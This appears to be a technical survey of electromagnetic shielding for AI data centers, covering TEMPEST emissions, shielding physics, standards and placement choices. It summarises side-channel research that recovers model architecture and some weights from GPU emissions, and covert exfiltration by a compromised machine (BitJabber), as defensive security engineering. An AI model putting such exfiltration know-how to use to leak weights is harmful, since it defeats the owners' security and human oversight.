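# Where to put the electromagnetic shield around high-power computers: chassis, rack, room or building

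## What a shield does and the four places to put it

An electromagnetic shield is an enclosure of conductive metal that takes away most of the strength of radio waves passing in or out. Governments have long shielded the rooms where they process classified messages, and armed forces have shielded command centers against the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Operators of large AI data centers now have reason to consider shielding too, because their machines hold very costly trained models and a single cabinet can draw as much electricity as a whole computer room once did. The shield can surround each server, each rack of servers, the room or the entire building.

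### How a computer leaks

Current flowing in a circuit produces electric and magnetic fields. The current changes with what the circuit is computing, so part of what escapes carries information. Security agencies call such signals compromising emanations. NIST, the US standards agency, officially defines them in its *compromising emanations* entry as unintentional signals that would disclose the information a system handles if someone intercepted and analyzed them. The study and control of these signals is known by the old code name TEMPEST.

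*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators give off steady radio tones. The strength of those tones rises and falls with the chip's memory reads and writes, just as the strength of an AM radio signal varies with the voice it carries.

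Signals also leave along anything that conducts. Gabrielson's *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities* lists cooling-water pipes, air ducts, building steel, telephone cables and power lines as accidental paths. Grounding a line helps less than one might expect because, by his figures, twenty feet of ordinary ground wire has an impedance of about 38 ohms at 1 MHz. The "grounded" side of a power line therefore still carries a radio-frequency voltage, which crosses the transformer on the utility pole, and the feeder beyond it acts as a very long antenna. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) identifies the coolant in liquid-cooled machines as another path. It is a design study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

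### What an eavesdropper could get from an AI model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich write that a leading model's weights take hundreds of millions of dollars of investment to produce and that a thief could easily use them. The usual scale of protection, from a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, runs from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL5). In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for the top level, assuming an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

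Published attacks have recovered much more about a model's design than about its weights. Xiao and colleagues recorded emissions from five consumer GPUs over 141,000 runs and trained a neural network to identify the number and types of a model's layers from the recordings. It was 97.6% accurate, and the method worked through walls and up to 6 m away. In a large data hall, a receiver 6 m from the computers would usually still be inside the hall. However, the 6 m range mostly reflects the use of a small antenna that fits in a backpack, since a preliminary trial with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 m.

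Weights are harder to recover. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network, but this took a probe held over an exposed chip and at least 100,000 recordings. The same study also detected radiation from a GPU running a small language model, using an antenna 25 cm away and then 100 cm away with glass in between. Recordings made with a fixed weight differed statistically from recordings made with random ones, so the radio signal depends on the weights, but this is a much weaker result than recovering them.

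*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examines why the remaining step is so hard. In its simulations, an attacker who received the leaked signal without noise needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, the standard encryption cipher. Making a working copy of an eight-layer image network took 5,000 recordings and an eleven-layer one took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. Rounding in the chip's arithmetic makes different candidate weights give identical results, and the data becomes less varied in deeper layers, so the attacker has less to compare. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

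On this evidence, owners have little reason yet to fear that someone outside will read a large model's weights directly from the chips' radio noise. Encryption keys are a better target because they are short, cryptographers have attacked them this way since the 1990s, and a thief who has copied the encrypted weights needs only the key. A compromised machine could also transmit data on purpose. MIRI cites an experiment called BitJabber, in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second through 15 cm of concrete. At that rate, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about 65 days to leak.

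Larger installations may be harder to eavesdrop on. Gabrielson notes that in even a medium-sized installation it becomes very hard to pick out one machine's conducted signal at a distance. He also reports that a US rule in force when he wrote required no TEMPEST measures at domestic facilities drawing more than 100 kilovolt-amperes on average. One modern AI rack can draw that much alone, so the rule is a poor guide to a hall in which thousands of chips work on the same model. Xiao and colleagues leave the case of many GPUs sharing one model to future work.

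### Keeping signals in and keeping pulses out

*Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a design handbook from the US Naval Facilities Engineering Command, distinguishes two purposes for a shield. It can stop equipment from emitting signals that reveal the data it processes (the TEMPEST purpose), and it can protect equipment from outside fields. For a data center, the main outside threats are the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) of a nuclear explosion, which can cover a very large area at once, and deliberate interference from a powerful transmitter near the site.

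Metal attenuates in both directions, so one shield can serve both purposes, and the engineers treat the construction problems as basically the same. TEMPEST adds some exacting requirements. Small leaks leave slight voltages on the shield's outer face, and any metal pipe that touches it will carry them away, so the handbook recommends a six-inch section of plastic pipe just outside the wall. Builders also insulate the whole enclosure from the building and ground it at a single point.

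Secrecy and pulse protection place different demands on the equipment that powers and cools the computers. If secrecy is the only aim, chillers and pumps can stand outside the shield, since they process no secrets, provided their pipes and cables pass through it properly. But a pulse reaches a chiller's control electronics as easily as it reaches the servers, and racks of AI chips cannot run for long once the coolant stops. An owner who wants to keep computing through a pulse therefore has to protect the cooling, pumps, switchgear and backup generators as well. Power lines need filters to stop faint signals from leaking out to eavesdroppers. Protecting against a pulse also requires surge arresters on the lines, because a long cable collects a large current and delivers it to the shield wall all at once.

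### Measuring a shield in decibels

Engineers state shielding effectiveness, or attenuation, in decibels (dB). If P₁ is the power that arrives at a point without the shield and P₂ the power that arrives with it, then

SE = 10 log₁₀ (P₁ / P₂).

Power is proportional to the square of field strength, so the same quantity equals 20 log₁₀ (E₁ / E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the electric fields without and with the shield.

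| Attenuation | Field falls to | Power falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| 60 dB | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 80 dB | 1/10,000 | 1/100,000,000 |
| 100 dB | 1/100,000 | 1/10,000,000,000 |

In measurements cited by Gabrielson, a single layer of dry brick barely weakens the field below 300 MHz and usually weakens it by less than 5 dB above that. Distance helps more, since in open space each doubling of the distance halves the field, a reduction of 6 dB. An owner with enough guarded land around a building may therefore need less metal shielding.

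How many decibels are enough depends on the listener. The Shannon–Hartley formula, C = B log₂ (1 + SNR), gives the maximum rate C at which a channel can carry data, where B is its bandwidth and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. MIRI uses it to calculate that limiting a channel 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits a second requires a signal 62 dB below the noise. A shield can provide part of that margin, and a jammer that raises the noise can provide the rest.

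A decibel figure is also incomplete without a frequency and a type of field. The two formulas agree only if the ratio of the electric field to the magnetic field is the same on both sides of the shield, and close to a source it is not. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command puts the edge of this near zone at the wavelength divided by 2π, which is about half a meter at 100 MHz. The wall of a server chassis is well within that distance of the circuit boards, while the wall of a large room is mostly beyond it, so the same metal can perform differently in the two positions.

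### The four placements

AI accelerator chips sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in pods, which are groups of racks that the operator installs and networks as one unit. A shield can enclose any of these units or a larger space around them.

Power, heat and data have to cross the shield wherever it stands, and at some point people do too. Power comes in through filters, networks of coils and capacitors that pass the low-frequency supply current and hold back faster signals. Nearly all of that power leaves as heat, in air or in liquid. Air goes out through a honeycomb of narrow metal cells, and liquid goes through a metal pipe welded to the shield all the way around. Both openings act as waveguides below cutoff, which are metal tubes that block radio waves whose frequency is too low for the tube's width. Wide pipes may need a honeycomb insert, which resists the flow of coolant. Data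 crosses most easily on optical fiber, because glass carries no current and fits through a thin tube. People need doors, which the Naval Facilities Engineering Command regards as the weakest part of the system because they are the largest openings and the easiest to damage in daily use.

Moving the shield changes how many openings the power and heat pass through and how much of the computers' own data traffic has to cross it, but it barely changes the total power and heat that cross.

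**Chassis.** The metal case of each server becomes the barrier, so each case needs its own power filter, coolant connections and fiber ports. The shield needs no door, but a technician breaks it whenever the lid comes off. It also complicates data links. In a rack-scale machine such as NVIDIA's NVL72, 72 GPUs work as one computer over copper links between units in the rack, and every one of those links would have to pass through the shield.

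**Rack.** A metal cabinet with conductive seals around its doors encloses everything in one rack. The copper links stay inside, but a heavy power feed, the coolant supply and return lines, and the fibers to the rest of the cluster have to pass through the cabinet wall. When staff open the doors for repairs, they expose only that rack.

Rack-level shielding can also be scaled up so that a single metal enclosure surrounds a whole pod. MIRI's paper design encloses eight NVL72 racks in sheet metal on at least five sides, with doors for maintenance and conduits with at least two right-angle bends for cables, water and air. Network traffic among the eight racks stays inside the enclosure. A pod that only answers users' requests can work with a handful of optical links, whereas training a model across many pods takes hundreds. The design would let inspectors under an international agreement limit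 what a data center's own operator could smuggle out, so it allows a slow leak that an owner guarding secrets might not accept.

**Room.** Steel panels, bolted or welded together, line the floor, walls and ceiling of a hall, and ordinary racks stand inside. People usually enter through a vestibule with two doors. Power and coolant come in through a few large entries in the walls, while chillers and transformers stay outside. Building columns may pass through the floor and ceiling, and builders must then box them in or weld them to the shield all round. Rooms of this kind were already large in 1988, when the Naval Facilities Engineering Command wrote that many systems needed more than 20,000 square feet (1,858 m²).

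**Building.** The shield forms or lines the outer walls and roof. It can enclose generators, pumps and switchgear along with the computers, which is useful for protecting against an electromagnetic pulse. Staff, deliveries and replacement hardware come through shielded entrances, and heat from the whole site has to get out through the shield. A shield this large expands and shrinks with the weather, so it may need expansion joints to keep the welds from cracking.

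Owners can also combine placements. Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding around the rooms where protected systems operate, and shielded racks inside those rooms for the machines that hold the weights.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on how well each placement works comes from calculations, written requirements, laboratory tests, installations in service and cost studies. Calculations predict how well a particular metal and set of openings should shield, but they do not account for bad welds. Written requirements state what a buyer demands, which may be something nobody has yet built for a hot AI rack. Only measurements of a finished enclosure with its power on and coolant running test everything together, and there are few public ones.

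Most public attenuation figures come from the makers of enclosures and filters, who test new products under favorable conditions. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command found that power filters required to provide more than 100 dB in the standard bench test gave 20 to 30 dB less over part of the frequency range in some early measurements on installed units. The filters lost attenuation because real wiring does not behave like the test circuit.

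Secrecy also limits the published evidence. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against emission attacks, but adds that outside researchers struggle to check because the designs are proprietary. Much of the TEMPEST literature is classified. NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, a US government test standard for emanations, was released with parts blacked out. In the transcription by Cryptome (1999), a website that collects government documents, the part on which media to examine has three headings, and only the one for electromagnetic radiation is readable. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this standard for SL5 rooms. Evidence on protection against a nuclear pulse is limited because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962, so engineers test against simulated pulses.

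## Calculations of attenuation: why openings and size matter more than metal thickness

The simplest calculation treats a shield as an unbroken sheet of metal. A radio wave striking the sheet drives currents in its surface, and these currents reflect most of the wave. The part that enters the metal weakens as its energy turns to heat. Engineers call these effects reflection loss and absorption loss, and add them in decibels to predict the sheet's total attenuation.

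### What a solid wall does

Absorption depends on the skin depth, δ, the distance in which the field inside the metal falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its starting strength:

δ = √(2 / (ωμσ)).

Here ω is 2π times the frequency, σ is the metal's conductivity, and μ is its permeability, a measure of how strongly it concentrates a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal attenuates the field by 20 log₁₀ e, or about 8.7 dB. Because the skin depth δ shrinks as frequency rises, a given wall absorbs high frequencies much better than low ones.

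The table shows this calculation for 1 mm of mild steel, which conducts about a tenth as well as copper. Permeability varies widely among steels, so the two low-frequency rows use a cautious value of 200 times that of empty space. The 800 MHz row omits the steel's magnetism because most of it is lost at that frequency.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Skin depths in 1 mm | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
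| 50 Hz | 2.1 mm | 0.5 | 4 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.15 mm | 7 | 60 dB |
| 800 MHz | 0.007 mm | 140 | 1,200 dB |

No instrument could measure 1,200 dB. The figure only means that wall thickness is never the problem at radio frequencies. Even foil is thick enough, since copper 0.05 mm thick gives 154 dB at 100 MHz in a worked example in LearnEMC's *Shielding Theory*.

Low-frequency magnetic fields are much harder to stop. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-419A*, on grounding, bonding and shielding, gives iron a permeability of 1,000, but 1 mm still absorbs only 13 dB at 60 Hz. For a source one foot from an iron sheet at that frequency, the handbook calculates 241 dB of reflection for an electric field and roughly none for a magnetic one. Copper reflects magnetic fields somewhat better, but a sheet 7.6 mm thick still provides only 30 dB of total attenuation against the same kind of magnetic source.

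How much of a magnetic field the metal reflects also depends on its distance from the source, so reflection differs among the four placements. For the mild steel in the table, the handbook's formula gives about 0.5 dB of reflection at 10 kHz if the source is 5 cm away, as it might be inside a server chassis. If the source is 3 m away, as in a room, the same sheet reflects about 31 dB. Leakage at such low frequencies carries little data because a slow signal can change only a limited number of times per second.

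In practice, the metal matters only at low frequencies. Robinson, Benson and colleagues (1998), in *Analytical Formulation for the Shielding Effectiveness of Enclosures with Apertures*, estimated that leakage through the walls of their metal test boxes would equal leakage through the holes at a frequency between 10 and 100 kHz. Above that frequency, the holes determine how well the box shields.

### Gaps and holes

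A shield works because current flows freely over its surface, and a slot forces the current to detour. *Shielding to Prevent Radiation*, an article in the engineering magazine *In Compliance*, explains that the slot's length matters while its width hardly does, and that the slot radiates about as well as an antenna of the same dimensions. A hairline gap along the edge of a panel can therefore leak more than a round hole with a larger area.

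*MIL-HDBK-419A* treats every defect as a path in parallel with the metal and adds up what comes through all the paths. The path with the least attenuation dominates the sum. If the walls of an enclosure give 100 dB and the door gives 60 dB, the whole enclosure gives about 60 dB, and thicker walls would make almost no difference.

A common estimate for a single slot of length L at wavelength λ is

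SE = 20 log₁₀ (λ / 2L).

The attenuation of a slot falls to zero when the slot is half a wavelength long. A slot 1 mm long gives about 44 dB at 1 GHz, where the wavelength is 300 mm, and about 24 dB at 10 GHz. A slot 100 mm long, such as the gap between two screws on a lid, gives less than 4 dB at 1 GHz.

These figures are pessimistic. Interference Technology's *Large aperture arrays can present special shielding challenges* gives the same formula with a multiplier from 20 to 40, depending on the shape of the hole. At 40, the 1 mm gap reaches 87 dB at 1 GHz and 47 dB at 10 GHz. The theory that Robinson and colleagues checked against measurements is closer to the upper value, since it predicts that shielding falls by about 12 dB each time a slot's length doubles. Reaching 100 dB at 1 GHz would require gaps shorter than 1.5 micrometers with a multiplier of 20, or shorter than about half a millimeter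 with a multiplier of 40. Ordinary screwed sheet metal meets neither limit, so builders weld the joint or press a conductive gasket into it.

The total leakage through several gaps depends on whether their fields arrive in phase. Fields from holes packed close together arrive in phase, so N equal holes reduce the shielding by 20 log₁₀ N decibels. Fields from gaps scattered around a large enclosure arrive with random phases, so their powers add and the reduction is 10 log₁₀ N decibels. A hundred of the 1 mm gaps would cut the pessimistic 44 dB at 1 GHz to 4 dB if they were close together and to 24 dB if they were scattered.

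*Slot and Aperture Coupling for Airflow Aperture Arrays in Shielding Enclosure Designs* (Li, Drewniak et al., 1999) tested closely packed holes on an aluminum box built to imitate a file server. One face had 252 square holes, each 1 cm across, and the team varied the number of open holes by covering some with copper tape. From 0.3 to 1.2 GHz, the leaked field was proportional to the number of open holes, so the full grille leaked about 48 dB more than one hole would. The paper's rule is that the leaked field is proportional to the number of holes times the cube of their width. By this rule, replacing each hole with four holes half as wide keeps the same open area for airflow and halves the leaked field, a 6 dB reduction.

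Robinson and colleagues found the same effect, more starkly, when they compared two vent plates with about the same open area. One had three slots 160 mm long and the other had twenty round holes 12 mm across. The plate with round holes gave up to 30 dB more shielding. Very small holes restrict airflow, which limits how far a designer can go, and Interference Technology writes that many vented enclosures do not exceed 30 to 40 dB whatever their material.

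### Tubes and honeycomb

An opening can be quite large in total and still leak very little if it is deep enough to act as a waveguide below cutoff. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command's formulas, converted to metric units, are, for a round tube of diameter D and length L,

cutoff frequency ≈ 176 GHz / D (in mm),

attenuation ≈ 32 dB × L / D.

The second formula holds up to about a third of the cutoff frequency, f_c. Closer to cutoff, the attenuation is the formula's value multiplied by √(1 − (f/f_c)²), which falls to zero at f_c.

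Honeycomb air vents usually have cells a quarter of an inch (6.35 mm) wide and one inch deep. Treated as a round tube, one cell has a cutoff frequency of 27.7 GHz and attenuates signals by 128 dB at low frequencies and 119 dB at 10 GHz. The rectangular-duct formula gives 99 dB at 10 GHz, so a builder who needs 100 dB at that frequency has little or no margin. Leakage through the cells also adds up, which is why the Naval Facilities Engineering Command wants each cell to exceed the attenuation required of the whole enclosure. Doubling the depth would double the attenuation in decibels but increase resistance to airflow.

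The same rule applies to fiber ducts. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (Denman, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes ducts an inch wide and a foot long at a Canadian radio telescope. Such a duct must hold only glass and plastic, because a wire or steel-armored cable running through it turns the tube into a coaxial line, which has no cutoff frequency.

Liquid cooling complicates the calculation. An empty 50 mm coolant pipe has a cutoff of only 3.5 GHz. For a shield that has to work at 10 GHz, the Naval Facilities Engineering Command sets half an inch as the width above which a pipe may need a honeycomb insert. Both figures assume the pipe is full of air. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water, which lowers the cutoff by the same factor. Filling a half-inch pipe with water lowers its cutoff from about 13.9 GHz to about 1.5 GHz, and a water-filled quarter-inch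 insert cell has a cutoff of about 3 GHz. Water also absorbs gigahertz waves strongly, which may make up for the lower cutoff over a meter or so of metal pipe but may not in a short stub through a rack wall. Designers should therefore measure the fitting with water in it instead of relying on the air-filled figure.

### Resonance

The size of an enclosure decides which frequencies it handles badly. Waves inside a metal box bounce between its walls, and at certain frequencies the reflections arrive in step and the field builds up until the losses balance what is coming in. Tesche, Giri and Nyffeler (2019), in *On the Behavior and Measurement of Electromagnetic Fields within an Enclosure*, give the lowest of these frequencies for a rectangular box as

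f₀ = (c/2) √(1/a² + 1/b²),

where c is the speed of light and a and b are the two longest sides.

| Enclosure | Two longest sides | Lowest resonance |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | 0.48 × 0.48 m | 440 MHz |
| Rack | 1.2 × 2.2 m | 140 MHz |
| Room | 10 × 20 m | 17 MHz |
| Building | 62 × 62 m | 3.4 MHz |

The chassis row matches a box that Robinson and colleagues measured, which did resonate at 440 MHz. At resonance, a shield can be worse than no shield. *On Symmetry and Asymmetry in Nested Electromagnetic Shields* (Ivanov, Demakov and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a 30 cm box with an 80 mm hole. At 1.1 GHz the attenuation was minus 20 dB, meaning the field in the middle of the box was ten times stronger than the field outside.

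A nuclear pulse and a computer's own leakage excite resonances in different enclosures. According to *MIL-HDBK-419A*, the pulse's spectrum runs from below 1 Hz to above 300 MHz. A room or a building has many resonances in that range, a rack has a few, and the chassis in the table has none below 440 MHz. Leakage at hundreds of megahertz and above falls among the first few resonances of the chassis, each of which causes a separate drop in its attenuation.

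In larger enclosures, the resonances are so close together that they overlap. The number of resonances below a given frequency is roughly proportional to the enclosure's volume and to the cube of the frequency. Below 1 GHz, the chassis in the table has six if it is 12 cm high, a rack has nearly 500, and a 10 × 20 m room with a 4 m ceiling has about 250,000. The field in such a room varies almost randomly from place to place, so engineers describe it statistically. In *Exploring Shielding Effectiveness of Shielded Enclosures*, Ghaffarlouy Raef, Marvin and colleagues (2025) therefore divide an enclosure's spectrum into resonant, transition and reverberant regions.

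Tesche and colleagues took published calculations for a box with a slot in one wall and scaled them to a room of 4 × 2 × 5 m with a slot 1 m long. Between 400 and 500 MHz, the attenuation near the middle of the room varied by as much as 70 dB, and at a few points and frequencies the field was stronger inside than out. The field was often strongest well away from the slot. The common test standard, IEEE 299, recommends testing at one frequency in each high band and avoiding resonances where possible. Tesche and colleagues argue that so few frequencies cannot describe the enclosure. A single decibel figure for a room or a chassis may therefore not show how much the attenuation varies with frequency and position.

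Equipment inside the box reduces the resonant peaks by absorbing energy. Robinson and colleagues found that ordinary circuit boards and blocks of absorbing foam both damped the resonance in their box. Parker (2018), in *Shielding Effectiveness of Reverberant Enclosures Containing Printed Circuit Boards*, notes that engineers generally quote attenuation for empty enclosures. A full rack therefore probably shields better near its resonances than its data sheet suggests, but its contents make little difference at other frequencies.

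Size also affects shielding below the lowest resonance. By Robinson and colleagues' theory, doubling every side of a box without enlarging its opening adds about 6 dB of shielding against electric fields and 13 dB against magnetic fields. If the opening doubles too, shielding falls by 6 dB and 1 dB respectively. They conclude that a small enclosure is generally preferable. That is sound advice when openings grow with the box, but it fits a data hall less well, because a door is the same size in a large room as in a small one. These figures also apply only below the lowest resonance, which is about 17 MHz for a 10 × 20 m room.

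### Seams

Dividing the same equipment among more enclosures means more joints. Replacing one cube with eight cubes of half the width doubles the total surface area and quadruples the total edge length.

The total length of the joints that people open in service grows even faster. Suppose a 10 × 20 m room holds 50 racks with 18 servers in each. With chassis shields, each server has a lid of about 0.45 × 0.8 m, and the 900 lids need about 2,250 m of gasket. With rack shields, the front and back doors of the cabinets need about 560 m. A shielded room with two personnel doors needs about 14 m. The room also has perhaps 800 m of joints between wall, floor and ceiling panels, but welders can close those permanently.

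Clemson University's *How important are the apertures in a shielded enclosure* says that leakage at seams and around wires usually matters much more than leakage through holes of a reasonable size. If installers left one bad spot in every 100 m of gasket, the servers would have about 22 bad spots in total and the racks five or six, while only about one room in seven would have any. A bad spot on a lid exposes only one server, though, and the lid is cheap to replace, whereas a bad spot on the room's door exposes everything inside. Small enclosures still need a lot of inspection, because an owner of 900 shielded servers has to maintain the attenuation of each one, and every repair puts one server's attenuation in doubt.

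### One shield inside another

Thiergart and colleagues ask for shielded racks inside shielded rooms. In practice each enclosure affects the other, so their combined attenuation may not equal the sum of the two figures. Without that interaction, 100 dB would be a fair first guess for a 40 dB rack in a 60 dB room.

An enclosure's attenuation depends partly on how it loses power. The power-balance method, which *Efficient Statistical Model for Predicting Electromagnetic Wave Distribution in Coupled Enclosures* (2020) builds into a larger model, compares the power entering each enclosure with the power leaving through openings, into the walls and into the contents. The average field rises until the two are equal. If an owner measures a room with open racks and then seals the racks, the circuit boards no longer absorb energy from the room, so the field there rises and the room's own attenuation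 falls. The method predicts only averages, and its predictions can be incomplete when the openings are small, as they are in a good shield.

Resonance reduces attenuation more. Ivanov and colleagues simulated a small box inside a larger one at frequencies up to 3 GHz and compared their results with measurements on aluminum boxes. At several frequencies, the outer box's resonances cut the inner box's attenuation by 5 to 10 dB. Layout had a larger effect. Setting the inner box off center, connecting the two boxes electrically and turning their openings at right angles to each other improved attenuation by 40 to 50 dB at some frequencies. A badly arranged pair could shield less than one of its boxes alone. At the inner box's own resonance, 2.6 GHz, the best arrangement gave 4.5 dB of attenuation and the worst gave minus 24 dB.

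The largest reported amplification, 58 dB, is for the field inside the inner box when the source is between the two boxes. Eavesdropping involves a source in the inner box and a receiver just outside the outer one. In that case the peak field rose from 4.2 to 307 volts per meter, about 37 dB. Both figures come from simulations of empty boxes with lossless walls and openings at least a quarter as wide as the boxes. A real rack in a room has far smaller leaks and far more absorption, so amplification this large is unlikely there. The results suggest facing the rack's door away from the room's door, leaving some space between the two shields, and claiming less than the sum of their separate attenuations until someone has measured them together.

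Shared cables defeat nesting more simply. A wire that passes through both enclosures without a filter at each wall carries its signal past both.

### Distance

Guarded land can replace a good deal of shielding, because the signal weakens by 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Xiao and colleagues reached a range of 6 m with their small antenna. Keeping receivers at least 192 m away would double that distance five times and weaken the signal by another 30 dB. By this estimate, a 70 dB shield with that much guarded land matches a 100 dB shield with a receiver 6 m away. An owner may need less shielding and less land if, as MIRI argues, a sufficiently slow leak is tolerable.

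Distance gives more attenuation at low frequencies. According to the Naval Facilities Engineering Command, the fields close to a small source fall with the cube of the distance, or 18 dB per doubling. At 10 kHz this near zone extends nearly 5 km. Low-frequency fields, which thin steel attenuates least, therefore fall off fastest across a site, at least when they come from a compact source such as a power supply and not from a long cable.

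Distance can replace shielding only within limits. An eavesdropper can recover some of the lost signal with a better antenna. At 1 GHz, a dish 3 m across gathers about 25 dB more than a simple dipole. Signals on pipes and power lines weaken much more slowly than waves in open space because they do not spread out in the same way. Distance from the fence gives no protection against a nuclear pulse.

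The position of the shield also determines how far a leak is from the fence. A server in the middle of a 62 m building is 31 m from the outer wall. If the fence stands 10 m beyond that wall, a leak at the server is 41 m from the fence, while a leak in a building shield is 10 m from it. The extra distance gives the smaller enclosure a 12 dB advantage. With 100 m of land outside the wall, the advantage shrinks to about 2 dB.

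### What the formulas leave out

The formulas here describe a shield's shape, but finished shields fail in ways that do not appear on the drawing. The Naval Facilities Engineering Command lists what limits real steel, copper and aluminum enclosures, in order: doors, bolted or gasketed seams, metal conductors passing through, vents and drains, cracked welds, corrosion between mating surfaces, and stray screws and nails. Painting a contact surface, or warping a door frame while welding it in place, can spoil an enclosure whose calculated attenuation is excellent.

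Doors also lose attenuation with use. A 1983 Army Corps of Engineers study, cited by the Naval Facilities Engineering Command, found that wedge and knife-edge doors lost as much as 15 dB in as little as four months of routine use. Knife-edge doors need maintenance about once a month. Doors with inflatable seals give the highest attenuation, but they typically take seven seconds or more to open, a noticeable delay for staff who pass through all day.

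Cables are the hardest part to calculate, because the filter on each one behaves differently under load. Heavy current can saturate the coils in a power filter, which reduces its attenuation at the low end of its range. This is a concern for racks that draw more than 100 kW. The capacitors also resonate, usually between a few hundred kilohertz and a few megahertz, and unless the manufacturer corrects for this, the filter's attenuation dips sharply below the usual 100 dB at those frequencies. Filter tests normally cover only a few fixed frequencies, so a filter with such a dip can pass.

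## Written requirements for shielded equipment, rooms and buildings

Standards specify the frequencies covered, the positions of the test antennas, and the decibels of shielding the finished enclosure must provide, all of which a calculation leaves open. Under the US military's standard for nuclear-pulse protection, the government may classify test results that show whether a particular enclosure meets the requirement.

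TEMPEST equipment standards limit the signals a device emits, while enclosure standards set how much a barrier must weaken a signal, whatever its strength. A server can therefore meet an emission limit without a shielded room, and a room can provide 100 dB of attenuation without reducing what the machines inside it emit.

### Limits on what a device emits

NATO's standard for equipment is SDIP-27. Its US counterpart is NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, whose full title Thiergart and colleagues give as *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics*. In this kind of test, a laboratory runs the machine on known data, looks for radiated and conducted signals that vary with the data, and compares their strength with a limit at each frequency. NATO and the United States keep the limits secret.

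SDIP-27 has three levels, based on how close an eavesdropper can get. Level A assumes about 1 m, as from the next room, level B about 20 m and level C about 100 m. The US standard has three matching levels, I to III. In open space a field is 26 dB weaker at 20 m than at 1 m, and 40 dB weaker at 100 m. If distance were the only consideration, level C equipment could emit 40 dB more than level A equipment. Outsiders cannot check how closely the real limits follow this calculation.

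A manufacturer subject to an emission limit can choose where to put the shield. One company might seal and filter each server chassis. Another might leave the servers unmodified, put the whole rack in a metal cabinet and submit the cabinet as the device under test. Both products could meet the same limit.

If a machine emits a signal of strength S at some frequency and the limit is L, both in decibels, the shielding must attenuate the signal by S − L. An owner of AI racks usually knows neither number, because the limits are secret and manufacturers do not publish measurements of a rack's data-bearing emissions. Enclosure standards take the simpler approach of requiring a large fixed attenuation at every frequency.

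### The attenuation figures

The usual US reference for shielded rooms is the National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), better known by its number, 94-106. For buildings that must keep working through a nuclear pulse, the equivalent is the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-188-125-1, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998). C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.

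Both documents give the required attenuation as a graph. The table takes its values for them from *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielding Principles* (2015), a guide by Krieger Specialty Products, which makes shielded doors. The guide also covers NSA 73-2A, an older specification for foil-lined rooms. Krieger's figures are secondhand, but they fit the written parts of the standards. The NSA's text requires measurements at exactly the frequencies that Krieger lists for each type of field, and it requires 100 dB from the power filters between 1 kHz and 10 GHz. The military text requires at least 80 dB from pipes and vents at 1 GHz, which matches Krieger's figure for the whole shield.

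The last two rows of the table come from templates that US military engineers edit when they write a construction contract. *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) covers welded rooms under 50 m². It comes from the Naval Facilities Engineering Systems Command (NAVFAC), which produced the 1988 design handbook under its earlier name. *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), covers shielded facilities in general. The numbers in both templates are defaults or options that the designer may replace.

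| Document | Magnetic field | Electric field | Plane wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA 94-106 | 20 dB at 1 kHz, 56 dB at 10 kHz, 90 dB at 100 kHz, 100 dB at 1 MHz | 70 dB at 1 kHz, 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 100 dB from 100 MHz to 10 GHz |
| NSA 73-2A (foil rooms) | 10 dB at 1 kHz, 20 dB at 10 kHz, 30 dB at 100 kHz, 40 dB at 1 MHz | 50 dB from 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 50 dB from 100 MHz to 1 GHz |
| MIL-STD-188-125-1 (1998) | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 70 dB at 20 MHz | No separate figure | 80 dB from 20 MHz to 1 GHz |
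| NAVFAC welded rooms | 60 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 200 kHz | 100 dB from 1 kHz to 50 MHz | 100 dB from 50 MHz to 10 GHz |
| USACE shielded facilities | 20 dB at 14 kHz, rising to 50 or 100 dB at 200 kHz or 1 MHz | 50 or 100 dB from 14 kHz upward | 50 or 100 dB up to 1 or 10 GHz |

Another common reference, IEEE 299, has no row because it is a test method. The owner chooses the required decibels of shielding and often the frequencies, so "tested to IEEE 299" on a data sheet means little without the measured result.

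The military standard has a newer edition, Revision A, which GlobalSpec's catalog entry *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* dates to March 31, 2021. The entry has a tag that appears to mean controlled distribution. Standards.ie's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021) also lists Revision A as current. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-188/125* page offers the public only the 1998 text and a short notice from 2005. The military row in the table may therefore be out of date, and a designer working to the standard today needs Revision A.

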